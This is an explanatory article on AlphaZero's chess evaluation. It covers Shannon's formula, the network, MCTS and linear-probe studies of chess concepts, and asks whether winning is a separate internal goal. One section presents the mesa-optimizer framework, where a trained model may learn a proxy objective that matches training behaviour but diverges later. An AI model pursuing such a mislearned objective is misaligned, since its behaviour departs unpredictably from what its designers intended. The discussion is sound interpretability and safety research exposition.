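# Chess concepts in AlphaZero's learned evaluation, and whether winning is a separate part of it

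## How AlphaZero judges a position and what a separate goal would mean

AlphaZero is a computer program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no human games or advice, and it learned by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), report a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

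AlphaZero's chess knowledge sits in a neural network, a mathematical function with many parameters, which are numbers set during training. Researchers found that weighted sums of the numbers it computes internally, known as linear probes, predict human chess concepts such as material balance and king safety. This finding does not settle whether the network has some notion of winning separate from its chess knowledge, or whether its evaluation consists only of strategic rules of thumb. Any answer has to distinguish the network from the full system, which also includes a search through possible moves and the coded rules of chess.

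### Evaluation written by hand

Chess programs score positions because they cannot calculate most games to the end. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, set out the reasoning. In principle every position is won, drawn or lost, so an exact evaluation function would return only +1, 0 or −1, and a machine that had such a function would play perfectly by always choosing the move with the highest value. Nobody can compute it for chess. Shannon put the number of variations from the starting position at about 10¹²⁰, so a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. As a substitute Shannon offered an approximate function:

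f(P) = 200·ΔK + 9·ΔQ + 5·ΔR + 3·(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5·(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1·ΔM + …

The sign Δ stands for White's count minus Black's. On the right-hand side, K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend, and M is mobility, the number of legal moves.

Every term after the king's is a rule of thumb. Shannon described such principles as generalisations from many games, with "a kind of statistical validity", and thought that probably any of them has counterexamples. The king's term represents checkmate. No legal game of chess continues to the capture of a king, but a program that calculates one move past checkmate reaches a position where the king has been captured, and the weight of 200 then outweighs all the other terms. Shannon wrote that this "artificially included" checkmate in the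 formula, and that any number larger than all the other terms together would do. Winning therefore has its own term, which a reader can change without changing the value of a rook.

Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero played in 2017, used a much longer formula of the same type. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives it as v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw, which multiplies each handcrafted feature in φ(s) of the position s by its weight in w and adds the results. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) uses the parts of this evaluation to define human concepts. The main ones are material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space, along with the total score. Some are intricate. King safety, for instance,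 depends on the number and types of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king, and on the pawns that shelter it.

None of these terms counts kings. Chess programs can instead leave checkmate to the search, the routine that explores moves. In *How does an engine determine mate and stalemate?*, Muller describes the simplest way to do this, which is for the search to return the maximum score as soon as a move captures the king. In such a program, the goal and the rules of thumb are in separate pieces of code.

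Formulas of this kind also give meaningless scores in the middle of an exchange, such as when White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back. Stockfish 8 dealt with this by using an extra search to play out captures before applying the formula. AlphaZero has no such extra search, so its network has to evaluate half-finished exchanges directly.

Stockfish no longer uses the evaluation terms from Stockfish 8. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a neural network that worked from basic inputs and was available alongside the classical formula, and version 16.1 removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether. Researchers still use the old terms because the terms define human chess ideas precisely enough to compute.

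### The network

AlphaZero uses a network instead of a formula. The network takes a position s and returns two outputs at once, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where p is a list of move probabilities, v is a single number for the value of the position, and θ stands for the parameters. McGrath and colleagues examined a version with the following structure.

The input is a stack of 119 planes, each an 8×8 grid that matches the board. Twelve planes mark where the pieces of each type and side stand, and two more record whether the position has occurred before. These fourteen planes repeat for each of the last eight positions of the game, which makes 112. The remaining seven hold the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters. The program always orients the board from the point of view of the player to move. The king gets a plane like any other piece, and no plane marks check, checkmate or which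 side stands better, so the network has to compute such facts if it is to use them.

The computation runs through 20 residual blocks. Each block outputs 8×8×256 numbers, 16,384 in all, which researchers call activations. A block copies the activations of the previous block, adds a correction, and sets negative results to zero:

zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹))

Here zˡ stands for the activations after block l, ReLU for the step that sets negative numbers to zero, and gˡ for two layers of convolution. A convolution repeats the same calculation at every square, using only that square and its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop on a long diagonal needs several blocks to cross the board. Each block adds to what came before, so some simple features last from the first block to the twentieth.

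Two output parts, called heads, take the activations of the last block as input. The policy head gives a probability to each of 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares, 4,672 in total, and the program then sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The value head returns v, a number between −1 and 1.

The policy head does not receive v, the value head's output. Both heads take the same activations as input, so when the network ranks moves in a single pass, without search, the ranking cannot depend on v. If a notion of winning guides the ranking, it must be in the shared blocks or in the policy head itself.

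### Self-play, the loss and search

Training starts from random parameters, and so from random play. AlphaZero plays games against itself and chooses each move by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a hand-written procedure that explores sequences of moves. When a game ends, the rules of chess fix its result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a measure of error that Silver and colleagues define as

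l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value head's prediction with the result of the game. Over many games from similar positions, the average result minimizes the average squared error, so v comes to estimate the expected outcome. If 60% of games from a position end in wins, 30% in draws and 10% in losses, the correct value is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A value of 0 can mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. A win counts the same however many moves it takes.

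The second term trains the policy head to imitate the search. The loss falls as the head's probabilities p come closer to π, which represents how the search divided its visits among the possible moves. The result of the game affects the policy head less directly, through the values that guided the search and through the shared blocks, which both terms adjust. The last term keeps the parameters small.

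In the 2017 training run this loop took nine hours, 44 million games and 700,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues ran a million steps and saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every thousand steps. In their run only a fifth of the games had to be played to the end. In the others a player resigned once the value fell to an expected score of 5% or less. For games that stopped this way, z rests on the network's own estimate that the game was lost, not on a checkmate.

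MCTS runs 800 simulations before each self-play move. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations. At every position s on the way it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + n(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, and p(a|s) is the policy head's probability for it. n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from s, and k is a constant. Suppose k is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has probability 0.6, average value 0.1 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. Move B has probability 0.1, average value 0.3 and 20 visits, and scores about 0.35. The next simulation tries B, although the policy head gave A a higher probability. When a simulation reaches a new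 position, the network evaluates it, and the resulting value v is included in the averages for the moves that led there. When a simulation reaches a finished game, the game's score comes from the coded rules instead. In match play AlphaZero makes the move with the most visits.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what this recipe amounts to. They proved that the distribution of visits approximates the solution of an optimization problem: find the probabilities y over moves that maximise

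qᵀy − λ · KL(p, y)

The first part is the chosen move's expected value, where q is the list of average values from the search. The second is a penalty for straying from the policy head's probabilities, where KL measures how far two distributions differ. The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so the full system stays close to the policy head's probabilities in a short search and follows the values in a long one. The designers devised the selection formula by hand, and the objective behind it became clear only with this analysis.

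### Where winning appears

Winning appears in AlphaZero in three places: the coded rules that score finished games, the result z used as the training target, and the value head's prediction v.

Programmers wrote the scoring rules and chose the training target, so both are explicit. The scoring rules apply during training and in every later game, whenever a simulation reaches the end of the game. The training target affects a finished network only through the parameters it helped to set. If the search and the rules are removed, v is the only one of the three that remains.

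Training pushed the value head's output, v, towards the expected result, but the network could arrive at the same v in different ways. The blocks might compute something like a long Stockfish formula, with thousands of context-dependent terms that add up to a good forecast. They might instead contain a feature that represents the result itself, which many kinds of advantage contribute to and which the policy head also uses.

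Even in the full system, the explicit goal has limited influence. If a programmer changed the scoring rules so that a draw counted as a loss, but left the network unchanged, the search would avoid draws that its simulations reached. It would still evaluate unfinished positions using values learned under the old scoring, and for most of a game, nearly all of its values come from such positions.

### Mesa-optimizers and why an explicit objective matters

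The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines terms for this kind of question. It calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters for ones that lower the loss. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below") and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

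The definition depends on what happens inside a system, not on what the system achieves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it does not search for ways to do so; its designer did the searching. One can describe almost anything as pursuing an objective, even if that objective is only to behave exactly as it does, but such a description does not help predict behavior. Knowing an objective that the system represents and uses to select its outputs does help, because that objective continues to operate in situations that training never covered.

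Hubinger made the same point in an interview with the podcast AXRP. A model with an internal objective and a model with only a set of heuristics can act identically throughout training and then differently in new circumstances. A model with an objective may also have learned the wrong one. In Hubinger's example, a model learns to solve mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, it may go to the exit or to the arrow, and nobody can predict which from its behavior in training. Material in chess is similar to the green arrow. The side with more material usually wins, so ordinary games seldom distinguish a preference for material from a preference for winning.

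The full AlphaZero system is an optimizer by construction, because it uses MCTS to search with the expected result as its objective. There are theoretical arguments both for and against the network alone being an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained to play chess well without an attached search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, but that a hard-coded search such as AlphaZero's reduces the advantage of learning one. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

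Having a separate goal is also different from being a mesa-optimizer. A network could contain a feature for winning that shapes its choice of move, even if it never compares plans internally. It could also search internally with a mixture of material and mobility as its objective, like Shannon's program without its king term, so evidence of internal search is not yet evidence of a separate goal.

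### Estimates and goals

"The evaluation is made of rules of thumb" can describe two quite different systems, and Shannon's formula illustrates the difference. The formula gives the king a weight of 200, so a line of play that wins the enemy queen but loses one's own king scores 9 − 200 = −191, and the program avoids it. If the king's weight is lowered to 5, the same line scores +4, and the program chooses it over an even position. Both versions value a queen at 9. In the original, those 9 points serve as evidence about who is likely to win, and the program disregards them once the outcome is known. The altered program can choose to win the queen even when doing so loses the game.

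The original's estimate is entangled because it uses rules of thumb to judge the chance of winning, whereas the altered version's goal is entangled because it pursues the rules of thumb themselves. The two will agree in most positions but disagree where the result is already clear and the usual advantages suggest a different result.

AlphaZero's loss function favours reading v as an estimate of the game's result. It gives no credit for material, and it penalises a network that overrates an extra rook in every game that the side with the rook still loses. But the search maximises whatever v measures. If some overrating of material survives training, the full system will collect material in positions where its simulations do not reach the end of the game. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell whether they came from a mistaken forecast or from a goal of gaining material. This ambiguity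 is one reason people who agree about AlphaZero's design can still disagree about its goal.

### Four signs of a separate goal

To show that the network has a separate goal, researchers would first have to find a set of activations that tracks the result of the game across positions won by very different means, such as a mating attack and an endgame with one extra pawn. A probe that predicts the result is weak evidence, because a sum of material, mobility and king safety also predicts it fairly well. The value head's output does not qualify, because it exists by design and the policy head never receives it.

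The choice of move would also have to depend on those activations. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, cannot establish causes, and may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept. The direct test is to alter the activations while keeping the board position the same, and see whether the preferred move changes as expected. The researchers warn that an artificial change can put the network in a state far from any that occurred in training, and incoherent output would then reveal little about how it normally works.

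A separate goal could be changed without altering the chess knowledge. In Shannon's formula, reversing the sign of the king term rewards losing one's own king and leaves all the other weights unchanged. The equivalent in AlphaZero would be an edit that makes the network play to lose, or to draw, while probes still read material and threats from it as accurately as before. If every edit that changes the result the network plays for also ruins its chess knowledge, the goal and the knowledge are entangled in the evaluation.

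Finally, a separate goal should override rules of thumb in positions where they mislead, such as when a queen sacrifice forces mate or when a player with an extra rook cannot stop the opponent from checking forever. However, a network may find the sacrifice through a finer rule of thumb about exposed kings, without any notion of winning. It may also miss the mate because one pass through 20 blocks did not calculate far enough, which would leave its goal unknown. The most informative cases are those where researchers can show that the network has computed the winning line and then check whether it plays it.

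## Which human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network

McGrath and colleagues carried out the main study of what AlphaZero's network represents, published as a preprint in 2021 and in revised form in a journal in 2022. They examined the network without search and looked for human chess concepts in every block and at many points in training. If a linear probe predicts king safety in new positions from a block's activations, that block must hold information about king safety or something that reliably correlates with it.

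If the network represents winning, it does so in these same activations. Researchers who know which chess concepts each block represents can narrow down where to look for a representation of winning and see what they might mistake for it.

### Concepts and positions

In this experiment, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. The simplest concepts answer yes/no questions. For example, one returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others return a count, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or a continuous score, such as Stockfish 8's rating of mobility. Besides the Stockfish 8 terms, McGrath and colleagues used 116 concepts they programmed themselves. Doggers's *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* lists forks, pins, contested files and a range of pawn features among the more specific concepts.

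The researchers drew 100,000 human games at random from the archive of ChessBase, a chess database company, and computed the concepts and the network's activations for every position. They then removed duplicates and, for each continuous concept, sampled 100,000 positions to fit the probes, 30,000 for validation and another 30,000 for testing. For yes/no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples so that a probe could not do well by always giving the more common answer. Some of these concepts are rare in real games, so the smallest yes/no training set had 50,363 positions.

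Because the probes use a fixed set of positions from human games, any change in their accuracy has to come from the network. AlphaZero's own games change as the network improves, so a probe using those games could become more accurate only because the positions had become easier to classify. However, the results describe how the network represents positions that people reach, which may differ from those in its own games.

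### The probes

The researchers fitted a new probe for each concept at every block of every checkpoint they examined, and left the network itself unchanged. For a continuous concept, the probe is

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

where z₁ to z₁₆₃₈₄ are the activations of one block, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. For a yes/no concept, a further function turns this sum into a probability. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise

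average of (g(z) − c)² + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

where c is the true value of the concept. The first part is the probe's error. The second is an L1 penalty, a charge on the absolute size of every weight, and λ sets how heavy the charge is. An activation keeps a weight only if it reduces the error by more than the weight costs, so most weights become exactly zero. The result is a sparse probe, which uses a small fraction of the activations. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, which means comparing how well probes with different values of λ predict positions outside the training data.

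The probe is restricted for two reasons. An unrestricted probe would have more than 16,000 weights to adjust, so it could fit accidental patterns in the training positions. A more powerful probe, such as a second neural network trained on the activations, could also compute the concept itself. King safety depends only on where the pieces are, so the second network might calculate it from their positions, and we would learn little about AlphaZero from its success.

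### Measuring accuracy

For continuous concepts, McGrath and colleagues report r² on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors. The denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always guessing the concept's mean, c̄. The following invented example has four positions whose true scores average 1.

| Position | True score | Probe's prediction | Probe's squared error | Squared error of guessing 1 |
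|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 1.75 | 10 |

Here r² = 1 − 1.75/10 = 0.825. An r² of 0.75 would mean a quarter of the squared error from guessing the mean remains, so the typical error is half as large. Squaring also gives single large misses a lot of weight. If the probe had predicted −1 for position D, the sum of its squared errors would rise to 16.75 and r² would fall to −0.675, even though its other three predictions were good.

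For yes/no concepts, the score is twice the share of correct answers, minus one. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

A probe might score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, so McGrath and colleagues compared the scores with three controls. They fitted probes to the raw input to find out which concepts a weighted sum can predict from the board alone. They also fitted probes to the network at step 0, when its parameters were still random, to check whether mixing the input in thousands of arbitrary ways made a concept easier to predict. Finally, they replaced a concept's true values with random labels. The probes for random labels scored zero at every block and checkpoint, which shows that the method does not find patterns where none exist.

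For many concepts, scores were also low on the raw input and in the untrained network, so the later increases came from computations that the network learned. The board already contains all the information about a concept such as king safety, and the learned computations change how much of it a simple weighted sum can extract.

### Stockfish's total score

The total score combines all of Stockfish 8's terms into one judgement of which side stands better. In their preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that a probe predicted this score with an r² above 0.75 after 10 blocks, in checkpoints from 64,000 training steps onward. They were surprised that the figure was so high, because AlphaZero had never used Stockfish's evaluation in training and the probe used only a small part of each block's activations.

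The probe would succeed on a network that only added up advantages and on one with a feature for the expected result, because both would contain something close to the total score. This result therefore does not show whether AlphaZero's network represents winning.

### Threats and checkmate

McGrath and colleagues' probes predicted with high accuracy whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. Accuracy for check, queen captures and Stockfish's overall threats score increased step by step over the network's first blocks.

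The gradual increase fits the network's convolutions, which carry information across the board step by step. The earliest blocks can detect a capture of the queen by an adjacent piece, but attacks from a distance become detectable only later. The researchers took this as a sign that the network computes possible moves over its early blocks.

Stockfish's overall threats score was harder to predict than individual threats. The score depends on both which threats exist and how much each is worth, and the network may weigh them differently from Stockfish. The information may also be spread over many activations, which the L1 penalty discourages the probes from using. The network probably computes at least some threats, since the probes could predict individual ones accurately.

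For many concepts, accuracy levels off after about the tenth block, but for mate threats it keeps rising through the whole network. Unlike most of the other concepts, a mate threat also depends on what the opponent could do next. To detect one by calculation, a player has to consider the opponent's moves, find one that gives check, and confirm that the king would have no escape. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network itself looks at least one move ahead and does not leave all look-ahead to the search. Training would encourage this, because the policy head learns to imitate the search.

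The journal version says more cautiously that one-step planning is "arguably encoded". This caution is reasonable because many mates in one follow familiar patterns, such as a rook reaching the back rank while the king's own pawns block its escape. A network could learn to recognise these patterns without considering moves one by one. A probe for mate threats would succeed whether the network recognised patterns or looked a move ahead.

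Of the concepts discussed so far, a mate threat is the closest to the goal of the game. The network contains information about how the game could end, and this information is easiest to extract in the late blocks. But a player facing mate has to respond immediately, so the network would need this information to choose a move even if it had no general notion of winning that also covered, for example, an endgame with an extra pawn.

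### Material, mobility and king safety

McGrath and colleagues programmed one material concept as a plain piece count. The input planes show every piece, so probes could easily predict either player's total from the raw input to the last block and throughout training. But they could predict the difference between the two totals only after the network had been trained, and accuracy increased with depth.

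In principle, a weighted sum of the input can give the material difference exactly, with +9 for each square where the player's queen could stand, −9 for each square where the opponent's could, and so on for the other pieces. But this takes hundreds of non-zero weights, which the L1 penalty discourages. One player's total is probably easier to predict from the input because both sides lose pieces as a game goes on, so a few signs of how far the game has advanced predict it fairly well. The researchers inferred that the trained network computes the material difference and stores it in a few activations that a sparse probe can use. The network was not explicitly trained to compare the two sides' pieces.

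Assessing mobility and king safety requires more calculation than counting pieces. McGrath and colleagues show the results for these two concepts as colour plots in the supplement and give no r² values for them in the text. They do report that r² for both rises sharply at around 32,000 training steps. Both concepts can therefore be linearly decoded from the trained network to some degree, but the text doesn't show how accurately, or which can be decoded better. The figure of 0.75 for the total score doesn't show this either, because a probe could reach it largely through material.

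Other concepts were hard to predict at every block. Several concern pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect the cause is the L1 penalty on the probe's weights. Tracking pawns takes more weights because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. A low score for a pawn concept is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

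### Concepts that fade in later blocks

In well-trained networks, accuracy for three of Stockfish's terms, threats, material and imbalance, unexpectedly peaked at an early block and then dropped steeply in later ones. The imbalance term scores combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops, beyond what each piece is worth alone. McGrath and colleagues note in the journal version that a linear probe could no longer predict imbalance by the last block.

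Stockfish's middlegame material score becomes harder to predict from AlphaZero's network in deeper layers, while the plain difference in material becomes easier to predict. These results are compatible because the Stockfish score includes adjustments for the position, although the preprint also refers to it as the difference in piece count.

McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations for the drops. The network may use the information in further computations and then discard it, or it may keep the information in a nonlinear form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Under both explanations, the concepts are intermediate steps and do not feed directly into the value or the choice of move.

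The drops are more informative because each block adds to a copy of the previous block's activations, so a concept fades only if later blocks change the activations that the probe relied on. The two heads are also very shallow. The value head consists of one small convolution and one weighted sum, so it has little capacity to decode information stored in a complicated form. A more flexible probe could test the second explanation by looking for imbalance in the last block, but if it succeeded, researchers would have to show that the probe had not calculated imbalance from the piece positions.

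Another possibility is that the network's late blocks evaluate imbalance differently from Stockfish. In the 2019 book *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan concluded from AlphaZero's games that it values unequal combinations of pieces differently from Stockfish 8. Doggers connects this with the probing results, in which the network's representation first comes to resemble Stockfish's imbalance score and later diverges from it.

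These drops would be expected if the late blocks merged material, threats and other advantages into a single estimate of the result, but they are equally compatible with a network that has no such estimate before the value head. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the late blocks either select moves or compute features outside the set of concepts tested. They also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations down into recurring patterns without predefined concepts, and most of the patterns it found in the later blocks remain unexplained. Both heads take their input from the last block, so a notion of winning would be most useful in the late blocks, which human concepts describe least well.

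### The largest errors

McGrath and colleagues also studied where the probe for Stockfish's total score went wrong. They took the probe at block 10 after a million training steps, where it was most accurate, and selected the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen.

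The probe's errors were greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. Suppose Black has just captured White's queen and White can recapture. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board, so it scores White as a queen behind. The probe's prediction was much better for White, as if it allowed for the coming recapture.

McGrath and colleagues had fitted the probe to reproduce Stockfish's formula, so ignoring the recapture would have made its predictions more accurate. It still overrated White, which suggests that the activations most useful for predicting an advantage already take the possible capture into account. Their explanation is that Stockfish resolves unfinished exchanges through its extra search, while AlphaZero's network has to evaluate them itself and so needs some look-ahead of its own.

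Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, attributes the errors to Stockfish's formula, which doesn't account for captures available on the next move. The two explanations are compatible, because if the formula leaves out a capture that the probe's prediction reflects, information about that capture must have come from the network.

Two further observations make it less likely that the pattern is a coincidence. First, the outliers clustered when the researchers mapped the activations with t-SNE, a technique that places positions with similar activations close together. Many other clusters of positions with extreme scores contained no outliers, so an extreme score alone does not explain the grouping. Second, the researchers report that this was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they tried.

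This evidence comes from only 12 positions and one probe. The queen is the most valuable piece apart from the king, and r² is based on squared errors, so queen captures would top the list even if the network handled all captures the same way. The researchers expect most prediction errors to be ordinary failures of the probe.

The outliers show that the network's evaluation at block 10 does more than add up the pieces on the board. But a better rule, which counts material after any immediate capture, would produce the same errors, so the outliers do not establish that the network represents winning separately.

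### The same concepts in an open network

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so outside researchers cannot repeat these measurements on it. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, used the closest public substitute, a family of networks called T30 from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that trains networks by AlphaZero's method. The T30 networks have 20 residual blocks and nearly the same architecture as AlphaZero's. They fitted sparse probes to 12 checkpoints for eight yes/no concepts, including check, mate threats, threats to either queen, doubled pawns and having more pieces than the opponent, and used random labels as a control.

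A study of Leela networks reports a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results for all the concepts. In the Leela networks, pawn concepts were represented more strongly in the early blocks. McGrath and colleagues also found stable results in a second AlphaZero network trained from a different random start. Together, these findings make it unlikely that the basic concepts were peculiar to one training run.

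In their replication, Hammersborg and Strümke did not test any of Stockfish's continuous scores, so they provide no independent evidence on mobility, king safety or the total score, or on the fading of threats and imbalance in late blocks. Leela's later networks use a different architecture, the transformer, so these results may not apply to them.

### Why a successful probe is not proof

The most basic weakness McGrath and colleagues discuss in their method is confounding. A probe for king safety may instead track something correlated with it, such as the number of enemy pieces on one side of the board. Testing on new positions does not solve the problem, because the two will be correlated there too.

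The L1 penalty can cause the opposite error, in which the probe misses information that the network has. The researchers give a hypothetical example in which 64 activations, one for each square, mark the square of an enemy queen that the player can capture. An ideal probe would give all 64 the same weight. But queens are rarely open to capture on some squares, so weights for those squares reduce the average error by less than they add to the penalty. The sparse probe drops those weights, misses those captures and scores below 1, although the network has all the information.

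Some concepts also depend on judgment. Whether both sides have rooks on an open file is a fact, but a threats score depends on how much weight Stockfish 8 gives each threat. Another engine, a later version of Stockfish or a grandmaster would give different scores. A low r² can therefore mean either that the network does not compute the threats or that it computes them but weights them differently.

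There is no set r² at which a concept counts as present. McGrath and colleagues rely more on comparing r² across blocks and checkpoints, and they regard a sudden jump to a high value as better evidence than the value itself. They acknowledge that this is a matter of intuition.

Even a perfect score would not show whether the network uses the concept. The natural test is to change only the concept and observe the output. In chess this is often impossible, as the researchers illustrate with a pinned queen. A black king on e8, a black queen on d7 and a white bishop on b5 stand on one diagonal. The bishop attacks the queen, which shields the king. To test how much the threat to the queen matters, an experimenter could move the queen off the diagonal, but then the bishop would give check. Removing the bishop changes the material. Adding a black pawn on c6 blocks the attack but changes the material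 and the pawn structure. Each edit alters several concepts at once, so a change in the network's output could come from any of them.

Winning is harder to isolate than a threat to the queen because any edit to the board that turns a won position into a lost one also changes material, threats, king safety or some other feature that affects the result. To show that the network responds to winning itself, researchers therefore need to change its activations or use positions where the side with the usual advantages is not winning.

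## How chess knowledge enters the network during training

McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes to checkpoints from the whole training run, so their results show when and where in the network each concept became decodable. The network might have acquired a general notion of winning early and attached chess knowledge to it, or it might have accumulated rules of thumb and corrected them as they failed. The order in which knowledge appeared is some evidence about which happened, though weaker than it first appears.

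Training ran for a million steps. Each step adjusted the network's parameters using 4,096 positions from a store of the latest million self-play positions, with at most 30 from any one game. Every 1,000 steps, a newer copy of the network replaced the one playing the self-play games, so the games improved along with the network.

### When concepts become decodable

For many concepts, including mobility and king safety, the probes do poorly at every block until about 32,000 steps. Their accuracy then rises quickly and levels off near 128,000 steps, with 87% of training still to come. McGrath and colleagues compare this with the sudden gains in ability others have observed in large language models, where training is also long and gradual.

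Some concepts do not stay level after that. Stockfish's threats score became easier to predict from the network and then harder again as AlphaZero grew stronger. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later blocks. A network whose play was improving is unlikely to have lost the ability to handle threats. More probably, its evaluation had diverged from Stockfish's.

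### First moves and standard openings

The policy head's choice of first move gives a second record of training, one that does not depend on Stockfish's definitions. White has 20 legal first moves. McGrath and colleagues measured how widely the policy head spread its probabilities over them, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of move a, and the sum runs over all 20 moves. Entropy is 0 bits if one move has all the probability and at most log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, if all moves are equally likely. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

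The untrained network scored 4.32 bits, which means it gave every move equal probability. After a million training steps, three networks trained from different random starts scored 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven or eight moves. All these figures are for the policy head without search.

Human players' first moves became more varied over time, the opposite of AlphaZero's. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares (1. e4), and the entropy of first moves was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play. McGrath and colleagues point out that the human records come from relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's history includes its play as a beginner.

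For the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's probabilities for opening moves stayed roughly uniform. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network adopted many of the openings that human players regard as standard. The move 1. e4 went from one option among many to an established choice within 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Four of Black's 20 possible replies to it (c5, c6, e5 and e6) have long been popular with human players. Their combined probability rose from 20%, the level expected by chance, to 80% by the end of this period. The network also tried and dropped moves. After 1. e4 e5, it quickly learned both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3 as reasonable continuations for White, then abandoned 2. d4 almost as quickly.

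McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn the value of the pieces and the benefit of mobility before it could recognise good openings. The timing is consistent with this, since the concepts and the openings both appear at around 32,000 steps, but it does not show that one caused the other. Both might instead have emerged once the search began to return reliable values.

Another reason to expect opening knowledge to come late is that the rules score only finished games, so the first reliable information concerns positions near the end and has to spread back towards the first move. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes a related pattern in a modified version of AlphaZero for other board games. The modified version starts self-play games from the positions it identifies as most useful for learning. In Go on a 9×9 board, it at first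 favoured positions 20 to 39 moves into the game, then shifted towards the opening as the agent became stronger. Results in Hex and Othello were consistent with this.

### Kramnik's comparison of four checkpoints

To assess how the checkpoints played, which probes and move probabilities do not show, McGrath and colleagues relied on Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the study's authors. They generated 100 games for each pair of neighbouring checkpoints at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. Kramnik described the differences in play before seeing the study's other results.

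| Stronger v weaker checkpoint | Result for the stronger | Main difference according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 v 16,000 | 100 wins | Judging material |
| 64,000 v 32,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | King safety when the two sides have different pieces |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | Judging which attacks succeed |

The published figures for the last pairing add up to only 80 games.

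At 16,000 training steps, AlphaZero's estimates of piece values were crude. It entered exchanges that lost material and then lost the game. At 32,000 steps, it evaluated material soundly but underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. The 64,000-step version could give up material for a long-term attack and win. The 128,000-step version sometimes accepted such a sacrifice, defended accurately and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference between the last two versions in positional play (slow manoeuvring for small advantages) and endgames.

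The preprint also reports matches from selected openings, some tactical and some positional. The results use the Elo scale, on which a lead of D points corresponds to an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. The 64,000-step version was stronger than the 32,000-step version by 365 points from tactical openings and 343 from positional ones. The 128,000-step version was stronger than the 64,000-step version by 152 points from tactical openings and 123 from positional ones.

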